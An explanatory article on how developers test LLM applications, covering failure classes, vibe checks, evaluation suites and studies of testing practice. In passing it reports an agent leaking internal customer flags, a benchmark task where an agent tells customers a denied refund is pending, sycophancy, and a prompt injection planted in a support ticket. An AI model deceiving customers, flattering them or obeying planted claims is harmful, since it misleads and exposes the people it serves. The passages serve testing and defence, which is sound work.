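# How developers test LLM applications before release

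## What an LLM application is and how it can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce new text, one short piece at a time. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool that turns a medical consultation into notes. Usually one organisation, the laboratory, trains the model, and another, the deployer, builds the product and offers it to users. The deployer often rents the model over the internet. A laboratory can also be the deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

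Before releasing an LLM application, developers want to know how it will behave. The usual ways to find out are chatting with it, reading samples of its output, running scored sets of test cases, and having a few users try it. Each method catches some failures and misses others. To see which, you need to know what the application consists of and how it can fail.

### The parts of an application

As an example, an invented retailer has a support assistant on its website that looks up the retailer's policy documents, can issue refunds, and handles 100,000 conversations a month. Companies already sell products like this. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an AI agent that looks up an order, processes a refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved. An agent is an LLM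 application that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three more additions to Amazon's customer-service agents.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The application's code assembles a text for the model from four parts: the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the policy passages that a search step has selected, the conversation so far, and a description of each tool the model may use. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request to run a tool, such as an order lookup. If the model requests a tool, the code runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a reply. The full record of these steps is called the transcript.

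| Part | In the support assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces each reply and each tool request | The laboratory trains and updates it; the deployer chooses it and a few settings |
| System prompt | Rules on identity checks, refunds and tone | The deployer |
| Retrieved documents | Passages on returns, delivery and warranties | The deployer, through the documents and the search step |
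| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, transfer to staff | The deployer, plus any outside company whose service a tool calls |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages and tool results | The user supplies much of it; the deployer decides how much to keep |
| Interface | Chat window, buttons, notices | The deployer |

The system prompt can be long. *τ²-bench* is a public benchmark (a scored set of test cases for comparing models) that simulates customer service. Its retail agent has 15 tools and works from a policy of 1,158 words, according to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026). A similar policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to identify the customer, refuse requests about anyone else's orders, and get explicit confirmation before it cancels or exchanges anything. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) must also refund exactly the amount that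 an eligibility check authorised. A programmer would write such rules as code in ordinary software, but here many of them are English sentences, which the model may not follow every time.

The model can also repeat whatever a tool returns. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent looked up a customer's profile and wrote a reminder in its planning notes not to reveal the internal flags. Its reply to the customer then listed those flags, including staff concerns about the customer's past refunds.

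The deployer controls most parts of an LLM application, but not the model that generates the text. The deployer can give the model instructions, supply it with documents, or train it further on examples from the deployer's field (fine-tuning). MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* describes these three techniques. The deployer may not know when the model changes, because providers may release a new version under the same name without notice, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

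In at least one well-known case, a company was held liable for its chatbot's words even though it did not control them. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and held the airline liable.

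### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A programmer tests ordinary software by choosing an input, writing down the expected output, and having the computer check that the program produces it. This still works for part of an LLM application. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into a shell of conventional code, a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. The retailer can test the shell this way, for example by checking that the refund tool rejects a negative amount. The method works less well for the prompt layer and fails for the model. A fault in one layer can also affect another. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the prompt and cause a faulty reply from the model.

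Outputs can vary between runs, which is one source of trouble. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable piece, identical requests can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the sum, which sometimes changes which piece of text is most probable. In the laboratory's experiment, as *GYROval* (2026) reports it, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.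 With arithmetic routines unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Much of this variation is harmless rewording, but some of it changes whether the customer gets the refund. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one with 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks and one of general assistant work, and set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. For each task they computed (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its outcome is predictable, while a task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent by this measure. The exact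 scores may not transfer to another product, because the airline benchmark was small and the researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to the tools on each benchmark.

A single pass therefore proves little. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts and so has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

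It can also be hard to decide what counts as a pass. The retailer's assistant can decline a refund in many acceptable ways, and a test that compares its reply with one stored answer would fail most of them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that whether an answer is acceptable can depend on who is asking. Occasionally the stored answer is worse than the model's. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its Claude Opus 4.5 model "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. The reply alone may not show whether the assistant passed, because it can announce a refund that the payment system never made, and only the payment record will reveal the error. A new deployer also tends to lack correct answers to compare with. Older machine-learning projects had to collect labelled examples for training and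 could keep some for testing, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a team that only writes a prompt has no such examples.

The last difficulty is that a small change of wording can alter behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. The whole system prompt is part of the input for every reply, so an instruction about one behaviour can affect others. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem (an organisation's own account of an incident), describes an example from its coding assistant, Claude Code. In April 2026 the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Although the instruction concerned length, a broader set of tests after release showed a 3% drop on one coding evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

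Customers' wording also affects how well an LLM application works. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when someone rephrased a request.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Model-level evaluation tests the model by itself, usually on standard tasks, while product-level evaluation tests the whole application in the setting where people will use it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. A model may follow instructions very well in general, but the retailer's assistant may still quote last year's returns policy because the search step keeps finding the old document. According to *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), existing benchmarks mostly measure the model's capabilities and don't show whether a given application is ready for release.

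An LLM application can get worse even when the underlying model does not, as the Claude Code incident shows. In March and April 2026, three changes to the product made it worse for some users but did not affect the API, which other companies use to reach the same models. Testing the models through the API would have missed all three problems.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. Under recital 97, in the *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only once it has further components, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Act separates the two to give model providers and system providers different obligations.

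### Eight classes of failure

Failures differ in how often they occur, what triggers them and whether anyone notices, so a testing method that finds one kind can miss another completely. The retailer's assistant could fail in at least eight ways.

*An application can consistently get a common request wrong.* For example, the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but the old document stays in the search index, so the assistant tells everyone who asks that the period is 30 days. If one conversation in twenty includes that question, the assistant gives 5,000 wrong answers a month.

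*Rare errors* occur only with an unusual request or combination of circumstances. For example, a customer who paid partly by gift card returns one item from a discounted bundle, and the assistant refunds the wrong amount. At 100,000 conversations a month, an error in one conversation out of 10,000 still affects ten customers a month. Such errors are likely to involve money. In an airline simulation by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

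*Intermittent faults* come and go on ordinary requests because something outside the conversation has changed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists timeouts, rate limits and partial responses among the conditions that live systems face but controlled benchmarks omit. For example, if the order database returns only half a record, the assistant may wrongly tell a customer that their order didn't include a kettle. Ten minutes later the same question gets the right answer, so the engineer investigating the complaint finds nothing wrong.

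*Errors that appear only late in long sessions* won't show up in a test that stops after three messages. When a customer arranges four returns over forty messages, a misunderstanding at the beginning may cause a problem at the end. Huo and colleagues describe how one flawed early step can affect later ones and become apparent only when the task finishes. Another of the Claude Code faults was of this kind. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, and users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive.

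*Regressions after a change* are things that used to work and now work less well. If the retailer's team asks for friendlier replies, the assistant may stop mentioning the returns label. The laboratory can also cause a regression by updating the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of two model families and found that behaviour got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. After one update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, replies became 14% less likely to mention customer-support information. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may drift less, but a deployer still depends on default behaviour that its prompt doesn't specify.

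*Behaviour that users like but that harms them* produces no complaints. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the company's instructions tell the agent not to say that a refund was denied, but to reply that the request is with the finance department, even though nobody has sent it there. A customer who gets that reply may well give the conversation five stars and wait for a refund that is not coming. The more common form is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people or flatters them at the expense of accuracy.

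*Failures provoked by hostile input* come from people who want the assistant to misbehave. The attack can be outside the chat message. In another task from the same benchmark, it is hidden in a support ticket, where a customer's comment claims that staff have already agreed to a full refund and a discount. An agent may accept this claim and repeat it as fact. Attackers look for weak points and return to them, so such a failure can be serious even if it is rare among ordinary customers.

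*Good answers that people misread or misuse* can cause harm even though the transcript contains no error. For example, an assistant correctly explains that refunds to a gift card arrive at once and refunds to a bank card take five to seven business days. The customer, who paid by bank card, notices only the part about instant refunds and spends the money that evening, before the refund arrives.

A single fault can belong to several classes. The idle-session bug was both a regression and a late-session error, which is part of why Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause.

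### The testing methods

Deployers have a handful of methods for finding these failures:

- In a vibe check, a person tries the system and judges it by impression, with no fixed cases or scoring rule.
- In a spot check, someone reads a limited sample of outputs to see whether they are acceptable.
- Red teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses.
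- An evaluation suite is a stored set of test cases with a scoring rule, which the team runs again after each change; practitioners call such tests "evals".
- A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores another model's output.
- In staff use, which the industry calls dogfooding, employees work with the product themselves.
- An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do.
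- In a gradual release, the deployer gives a new version to a small share of traffic and widens it if nothing goes wrong.

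## What development teams say they do, and what their code shows

Nobody keeps a register of which testing methods deployers use, so researchers have had to ask developers what they do or search published code for tests. Each approach misses things the other can pick up. A code search won't find the afternoon a developer spent chatting with a prototype, because that leaves no file. Developers asked how they test their chatbot may not think to mention the hundreds of small automatic checks on the software around it.

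### What developers report

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build LLM applications, at organisations with fewer than five staff to more than 500. Their products included a healthcare speech system, a voice interface for cars and a tool for analysing legal documents. Most used a model from an outside laboratory. The researchers wanted to hear from teams without the dedicated testing staff and tools of a big technology company.

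The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices, four of which are ways of testing. Of the 19 people, 17 collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts in the field, 13 ran automated tests, and 12 did vibe checks, which the researchers defend as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models. The other six practices support testing, such as deciding what counts as a good answer (14 people), choosing measurements (14) and persuading colleagues that testing deserves time (10). Only six people described documenting their methods for others to reuse.

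The figure of 13 for automated tests is based on a broad definition. It includes people who consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, and people who used older measures that score a text by its overlap with a reference answer. Only three used a model to grade their own product's output. Nobody reported running the big public benchmarks on a finished product, and one participant called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

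User feedback was often uninformative too. Teams commonly collected it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and star ratings, but six participants questioned how much they could learn from these. One who worked on legal research explained that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't identify which. Watching people use the product could be more informative. A participant who worked on a car's voice interface described sessions in which users thought aloud and were delighted with results that the technical staff saw as bugs.

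Eleven participants were trying to make their informal checks repeatable, but most had made less progress than they wanted. One described the current approach as "not at all scientific".

These counts show which methods came up in a conversation of 45 to 60 minutes, not how often a team uses them or whether it does so before each release. Vibe checks may not be rarer than user feedback, despite counts of 12 and 17, because someone who chats with the prototype every day may not think of that as evaluation.

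*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers agents already in use. It combines 20 detailed case studies with a survey that drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them from people working on deployed systems. According to the abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation".

That claim goes further than the data. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Human checking was chosen by 23 people, model graders by 16 and fixed rules by 13 (the reported 74%, 52% and 42%). Twelve people chose both human checking and model graders. These answers show which methods a team uses, but not which one it mainly depends on. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval around 74% would run from about 57% to 86%, and model graders lead fixed rules by only three respondents.

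The "human" category also covers more than testing. It includes experts who check outputs during development and people who approve an agent's work while it is in use, such as an engineer who decides whether to carry out a suggested repair to a live system. If the retailer from the previous section had a clerk approve every refund, it could select this category without ever having tested its assistant.

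In the case studies, 15 of the 20 teams had no stored set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, which mostly find failures after users have encountered them. Of the other five teams, one built a set from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. In regulated fields such as insurance, which lack public data, collecting and labelling the cases took months. When a company customises its agent for each client, a test set made for one client doesn't fit the next.

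Teams made up for thin testing by limiting what the agent could do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% served the company's own employees. Some agents in the case studies could read data but not change it. Relying on such limits instead of thorough testing may be sensible for an internal tool that drafts a bug report for an engineer. It is harder to justify for the retailer's assistant, which talks to the public and pays out refunds by itself.

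Teams at Microsoft have far more support. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied them through 26 interviews and a survey. Most of the researchers also worked at Microsoft. They emailed 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories containing LLM features. Of the 332 who replied, 182 went on to the questions about LLMs. The researchers expected a low response rate because many contributors to these repositories would never have worked on the LLM features themselves.

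In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported that testing took manual effort, and 36.3% reported that proper evaluation was lacking or inconsistent. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport both findings, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. They treat a share of respondents as a share of effort in the first case and reverse the finding in the second.

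About half of the respondents (49.7%) saw a large gap between what they measured before release and in live use. Ten of the 26 interviewees mentioned bugs that had reached production. One engineer described a feature that occasionally printed its own instructions.

Nahar and colleagues also asked which methods people had tried and whether they had found them useful. The share who had tried a method and found it useless was between 0% and 3.3% for every method with a reported figure. But "satisfied" includes people who found a method only "somewhat useful", so the answers don't show whether a method catches many failures or is merely better than nothing. The researchers say they did not rigorously test how well any of the methods work.

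The three studies give these figures for the methods that the previous section listed:

| Method | van der Maden and colleagues, 19 interviewees | *Measuring Agents in Production* | Nahar and colleagues, Microsoft survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe check | 12 | – | – |
| Checking by people | 15 consulted experts, 17 collected user feedback | 23 of 31 respondents | 76.6% reported manual effort |
| Model grader | 3 | 16 of 31 respondents | 50.6% |
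| Fixed rules | – | 13 of 31 respondents | 43.3% had checks that accept a range of outputs |
| Stored test set | – | 5 of 20 case studies | 29.6% ran offline tests on a schedule |
| Red teaming | – | – | 48% |
| A/B test | – | – | 36.7% |
| Gradual release | – | – | All the teams interviewed |

A dash means only that the study gives no separate figure. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each study defined its categories differently. The studies differ most clearly on model graders, which about half of respondents reported using in two studies and three of 19 people reported using in the other. Much of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers asked. Microsoft gives its teams frameworks for model grading, while van der Maden and colleagues sought people without such frameworks.

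Practice may also have changed since then. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents, which write, test or repair code. They held the interviews between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more people. Interviewees described a move towards "evaluation-driven development", in which a team decides early how it will score the agent and uses the scores to guide the work, where it might once have tested only at the end. The researchers identified five changes in working practice, including this one, and between 71% and 95% of survey respondents agreed with each.

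I would not read those percentages as the share of teams that work this way.

The survey asked people whether they agreed with the researchers' own conclusions, and people tend to agree with plausible statements. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at big technology companies. Of the 80 survey respondents, 55 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, where the researchers screened them by their descriptions of an agent they had built. Software engineering is also an unusually easy field to test in. *Measuring Agents in Production* notes that a compiler and software tests can check a coding agent's work immediately, whereas the mistakes of an agent that handles insurance may show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

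### What ordinary software tests catch

Published code gives a different view, but interpreting it requires knowing how ordinary software tests work in an LLM application. Usually, the programmer replaces the model with a stand-in, called a test double or mock, that returns a prewritten reply. The test then checks what the rest of the software does with that reply.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduce a typical test in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*. The code under test sends text to OpenAI and gets back an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The test intercepts the request before it leaves the computer, supplies a saved response from a file, and checks that the code returns a result containing numbers. The test is quick and free to run, and its outcome doesn't depend on the model's output, which can vary between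 runs.

The retailer could test refunds in the same way. A programmer writes a tool request that the model might produce, such as a £40 refund on a £30 kettle, passes it to the code and checks that the code rejects it. To look for some intermittent faults, the programmer can also make the stand-in return half an order record, or nothing, and check whether the software handles this.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, point out that many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, such as misreading a tool's argument, losing a session setting or returning the wrong result from a file operation. To a user, any of these can look like poor reasoning by the model. An ordinary test could also catch a bug like the idle-session one in Claude Code, but only if somebody thought to simulate the idle hour and several more turns after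 it.

Ordinary tests can also check limits on the agent's actions. Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, has tests that check that forbidden websites stay blocked, that adding login text to a web address doesn't bypass the block, and that the software removes password fields from its page snapshots. These limits are valuable because they hold even when the model makes a bad decision.

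But they work only where developers put them. Dai and colleagues found that agents often have several ways to take the same action. An agent might be able to delete a file through a file tool, a command line or an added plugin, and a test of the file tool doesn't cover the other two.

A test with a stand-in cannot catch a bad reply from the real model. If the retailer's assistant starts telling customers that they have 30 days to return a kettle, every such test will still pass, because the prewritten reply hasn't changed. To catch the error, a test has to run the actual model and judge its reply.

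One published test that Hasan and colleagues reproduce runs an agent that retrieves résumés, then uses a model to grade whether the output names only the right company. The test passes if the score is at least 0.7. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, has tests that check whether the agent chooses the expected tools over several steps.

### What the published code contains

Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. The projects came from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and each had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The researchers read each project's documentation, code and tests, and recorded four kinds of testing:

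| Kind of test | Projects | Share | What such a test might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% | Whether the software saves a session's settings |
| Security and safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | Whether a forbidden website stays blocked |
| Evaluation, benchmark or red-team material | 78 | 49.7% | Whether the agent picks the right tools for a task |
| Prompt-injection and similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% | Whether text from an untrusted file can redirect the agent |

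In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, file or message, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. The false claim in a support ticket, described in the previous section, is similar. Only eight projects had tests for this kind of attack, and even that count may be too high. One test that Dai and colleagues give as an example checks that the software assembles its prompts in the right order and rejects file names containing certain characters. Those checks on the code are useful, but they don't show whether the model would obey a planted instruction.

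The gap is widest in security testing. In 45 of the projects, Dai and colleagues identified a path by which outside text could influence a later action, such as running a command or disclosing data. Of these projects, 97.8% had no prompt-injection or adversarial test. The researchers call the paths candidates for review because they did not confirm that an attack would succeed.

Developers were much more likely to restrict an agent than to test how it behaves under attack. Of the 148 projects whose agent could run commands affecting its host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control. Teams in the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* also relied on human approval and narrow permissions.

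The counts show only whether a project contains at least one test of a given kind, so a project with a single old evaluation script counts the same as one that runs thousands of cases before every release. Hasan and colleagues looked at the tests themselves. They searched GitHub in June 2025 and collected 39 frameworks (reusable toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications built with such frameworks. They then hand-sorted a sample of the almost 127,000 test functions (small test programs) in these projects, 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications.

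Around 1% of the tests in each sample dealt with prompts, and about 5% dealt with the model (18 tests in the frameworks and 19 in the applications). By far the largest group, with 112 and 149 tests, covered tools, databases, data processing and similar parts. In older machine-learning software, tests of the model took up 24–30% of the effort. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers focus on testing parts whose input they can control and whose output they can predict. This is understandable, but it leaves the prompt almost untested even though providers can change the model it runs on.

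The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on about four tests in each sample, so the true share could easily be half or double. Ten projects accounted for about 70% of the applications' tests, and since the researchers drew from each project in proportion to its number of tests, those ten will have dominated the sample as well. Sorting tests by the part they examine also involves judgement. On a trial batch, two of the researchers agreed only moderately until a third settled their differences.

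Half the projects in one study had evaluation material, while only about 1% of the tests in the other touched prompts, but the first figure is a share of projects and the second is a share of tests. One evaluation script can run hundreds of cases and still be a single file among thousands of ordinary tests. Hasan and colleagues also counted only Python functions in files whose names begin with "test_", so their data would miss an evaluation suite that consists of a data file and a script with some other name, as in one project that Dai and colleagues describe.

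The same rule hides how many applications have hardly any tests. Hasan and colleagues had 1,144 applications with at least two contributors and regular activity, then removed the 705 that had fewer than two test files with the standard name. Some of the removed projects may keep their tests under other names or in another programming language, but the 439 that remained have the most visible testing. Dai and colleagues' 87.3% comes from a more popular group of projects, so it probably doesn't describe typical agent software either.

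### Why a repository may not show the testing

In both the interviews and the code, automated tests of the model's output are much less common than other kinds of checking. This evidence doesn't show how much testing teams do in total, because a public repository may leave out much of it.

The most obvious gap in the code is testing done by hand. The teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on vibe checks, expert reviews and conversations with users, all of which may leave no trace in the code. Good test cases may also be too sensitive to publish. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and a test set drawn from their real work could contain the same data.

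A company may also publish an agent's code but keep its evaluations private. The projects that Dai and colleagues studied include coding agents from OpenAI and Google, and the tests these companies run internally before a release might not appear on GitHub. Tests that call a real model cost money and need an access key, so even a small team has a reason to run them outside its public repository.

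A repository can also make an application look better tested than it is. A file may contain tests that nobody has run for months. Hasan and colleagues found that many applications contained whole directories copied from the framework they used, including its tests, so the researchers had to remove the duplicates before counting.

The developers whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed described evaluation-driven development, but half the open-source projects in Dai and colleagues' snapshot had no visible evaluation material. Both findings date from the first half of 2026, and both could be right, because most of the interviewees worked at big technology companies, where much of the testing may be private.

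### Whether testing more prevents failures

Self-reports have weaknesses that a larger sample would not remove. People who volunteer to talk about testing probably care about it more than those who don't, and few want to tell a researcher that they barely tested a product before releasing it. One person often speaks for a whole team. "Evaluation" can mean anything from glancing at a leaderboard to running a thousand test cases. None of the interviewers watched a team decide whether to release something, so the interviews don't show how often a bad test result stopped a release.

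The larger gap is that none of these studies connects testing with results. A developer deciding where to spend the next month can't learn from them whether teams with evaluation suites have fewer failures after release than teams that rely on vibe checks, or by how much. Nahar and colleagues measured adoption and satisfaction. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard or test existed, and state that this doesn't show whether it works in use.

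Such a comparison would be hard to make. Somebody would have to record what each team tested before release, then count failures afterwards in the same way for every team, using products with similar users and risks. Many companies can't count their own failures reliably. Developers at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that privacy rules kept them from reading commercial customers' conversations, and that few users click the feedback buttons.

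Even with good records, a simple count of failures could make teams that test carefully look worse than teams that don't. Teams with risky products have more reason to test, but they may still have more serious failures than a team whose chatbot suggests recipes. A team that tests carefully is also likely to monitor its product carefully, so it will find failures that a less attentive team misses.

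## Trying the system by hand: the vibe check

Without data on how many failures each testing method prevents, we have to judge a method by how it works. The quickest is the vibe check, in which a developer opens the application, types something and judges the reply by impression. A developer at the retailer might ask the support assistant about a broken kettle, then about a return without a receipt, then swear at it, and decide that it seems about ready. The developer makes up the requests along the way, using each reply to decide what to try next.

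Other methods also depend on human judgement. In a spot check, someone at the retailer reads the replies in fifty of yesterday's conversations instead of inventing requests. In a usability test, the team watches customers try to return a kettle and notes where they get stuck. In an expert review, someone with knowledge the team lacks, such as a consumer lawyer, checks whether the replies are right. The boundaries between these methods and a vibe check are loose in practice. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, a blog post, treats paid human rating as a vibe check spread over more people.

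### What testers do

Twelve people told van der Maden and colleagues about their vibe checks, but only three could explain at all clearly what they did. Others spoke of a "gut feeling", and one still called the checks "irreplaceable".

Some testers try to make the system fail, which one called "hammering" it. A data scientist at a large company deliberately used a flawed prototype so that colleagues would see the errors and start considering what safeguards to build.

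A designer working on a creative-writing assistant was far more methodical. The designer ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and checked whether each reply, spoken aloud, sounded like a real person and like that character. The designer marked each reply in a "gigantic spreadsheet" to see which prompt was doing best. This is close to an evaluation suite, except that the scores came from one person's judgment, and the designer still described the result as "based on vibes".

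Another participant, who worked on an educational platform, turned reactions into written criteria. When they disliked an output, they asked what was wrong with it and added the answer to a list of quality markers. A model then used the list to pick out strong and weak passages, and the participant made the final decision. At the retailer, a tester might feel that a reply is cold, reread it, and notice that it quotes the returns policy before acknowledging that the kettle arrived broken. The tester might then write down "Acknowledge the problem before quoting policy," which a colleague can check without sharing the tester's taste.

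A vibe check can also help developers prepare for a larger test. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement first prompted a model by hand to learn what to look for. The data scientist then generated many more samples with different models, prompts and temperature settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

### A survey and a definition

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied vibe checks mainly among people comparing models for their own use. They surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, of whom 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had encountered one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying a task from their own work and comparing two models side by side. When judging the output, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well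 it fitted their way of working.

Almost all the respondents used AI daily and only 6% were non-technical, so they were not typical users. The survey defined vibe-testing so broadly, as judging a model by trying it on your own prompts or tasks, that it is surprising 18% didn't answer yes. The 86% figure includes anyone who had ever noticed a mismatch between a benchmark and their own impression, and a mismatch doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

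The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news sites. Each had to describe at least one concrete test and give a subjective judgement. Two language models extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. (They had chosen those two models by vibe-testing.)

From this material they defined a vibe test as one in which the evaluator adapts both the input and the criteria for judging the output. They list seven ways inputs vary, such as task difficulty and how much the prompt leaves unspecified, and eleven for outputs, including clarity, tone and how tiring the answer is to read. Two testers can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, since they may have asked for different things or wanted different answers to the same request.

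### How much the tester's choices matter

To measure the effect of these choices, Itzhak and colleagues automated them:

1. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and gave each one weights from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity.
2. They took 100 short programming problems from a public benchmark. A language model rewrote each problem the way each user might put it, keeping the task the same. As a control, they also made neutral rewordings that said nothing about the user.
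3. Two models answered every version.
4. The benchmark's own tests checked the code. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, model graders compared the two answers from the user's point of view, and the weights decided the winner. The graders saw each pair in both orders, because order can sway them.

One of the four matchups was between GPT-5.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won.

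| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Prompt rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Rewriting the prompts reversed the result for the beginner. GPT-5.1 tended to give short, direct solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. GPT-5.1 became much more competitive when the prompt asked for an explanation, as a beginner's prompts do and benchmark prompts don't. Longer prompts don't explain the whole shift, since adding only one to three words, as in "write a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's share from 0.03 to 0.16.

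The grading criteria mattered at least as much. On the same original prompts, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons when the graders judged for a beginner and 91% when they judged for an advanced developer.

The reversal almost entirely reflected which of two working programs a beginner would prefer, rather than differences in correctness. When the researchers counted a problem as a tie whenever both models solved it, 94% of the beginner's comparisons on the original prompts were ties, as were 86% on the rewritten ones. That preference is useful for choosing a tutor, but it would not help the retailer find out whether refunds are correct.

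The reversal is also less secure than it looks from the headline figures. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, competed, and was one of the three graders. Removing both competitors from the grading lowered the beginner's 0.77 only slightly, to 0.72. But when a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did no grading, its share rose only to 0.40, so GPT-OSS-20B still won. GPT-OSS-20B was one of the two graders in that version, which may have tilted the result in its favor. In another matchup, between two sizes of the Qwen3 model, rewriting made no difference for the beginner.

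Human graders have not confirmed the reversal either. Six graduate students compared answers from two of the other matchups. On the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the model graders 89% of the time. On the rewritten prompts, those figures fell to 40% and 50%. The sample included only eight comparisons on rewritten prompts, and some students admitted to skimming the longest answers, so the low agreement may reflect tired readers or a fault in the grading. Every test was also a single coding request with a single reply, unlike a forty-message conversation about four returns.

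The evidence is stronger for the effect of changing only the criteria, because it relies on the original prompts, where people and graders mostly agreed with each other. But the researchers had picked comparisons on which at least two graders already agreed.

### Whether informal testing is necessary

Earlier researchers mostly treated manual testing as a burden or as a phase that would end when better measurements arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it is a necessary adaptation to the way LLM products work. Their argument has four premises:

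- Laboratories build models for general use, but a deployer needs a model to do a particular job. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it will, so the team has to devise its own tests.
- The team has no correct answers to compare with, outputs vary between runs, and users can reasonably disagree about quality.
- Familiar scores don't tell the team what to change. A low score could come from the prompt, the search step, the temperature setting or the model.
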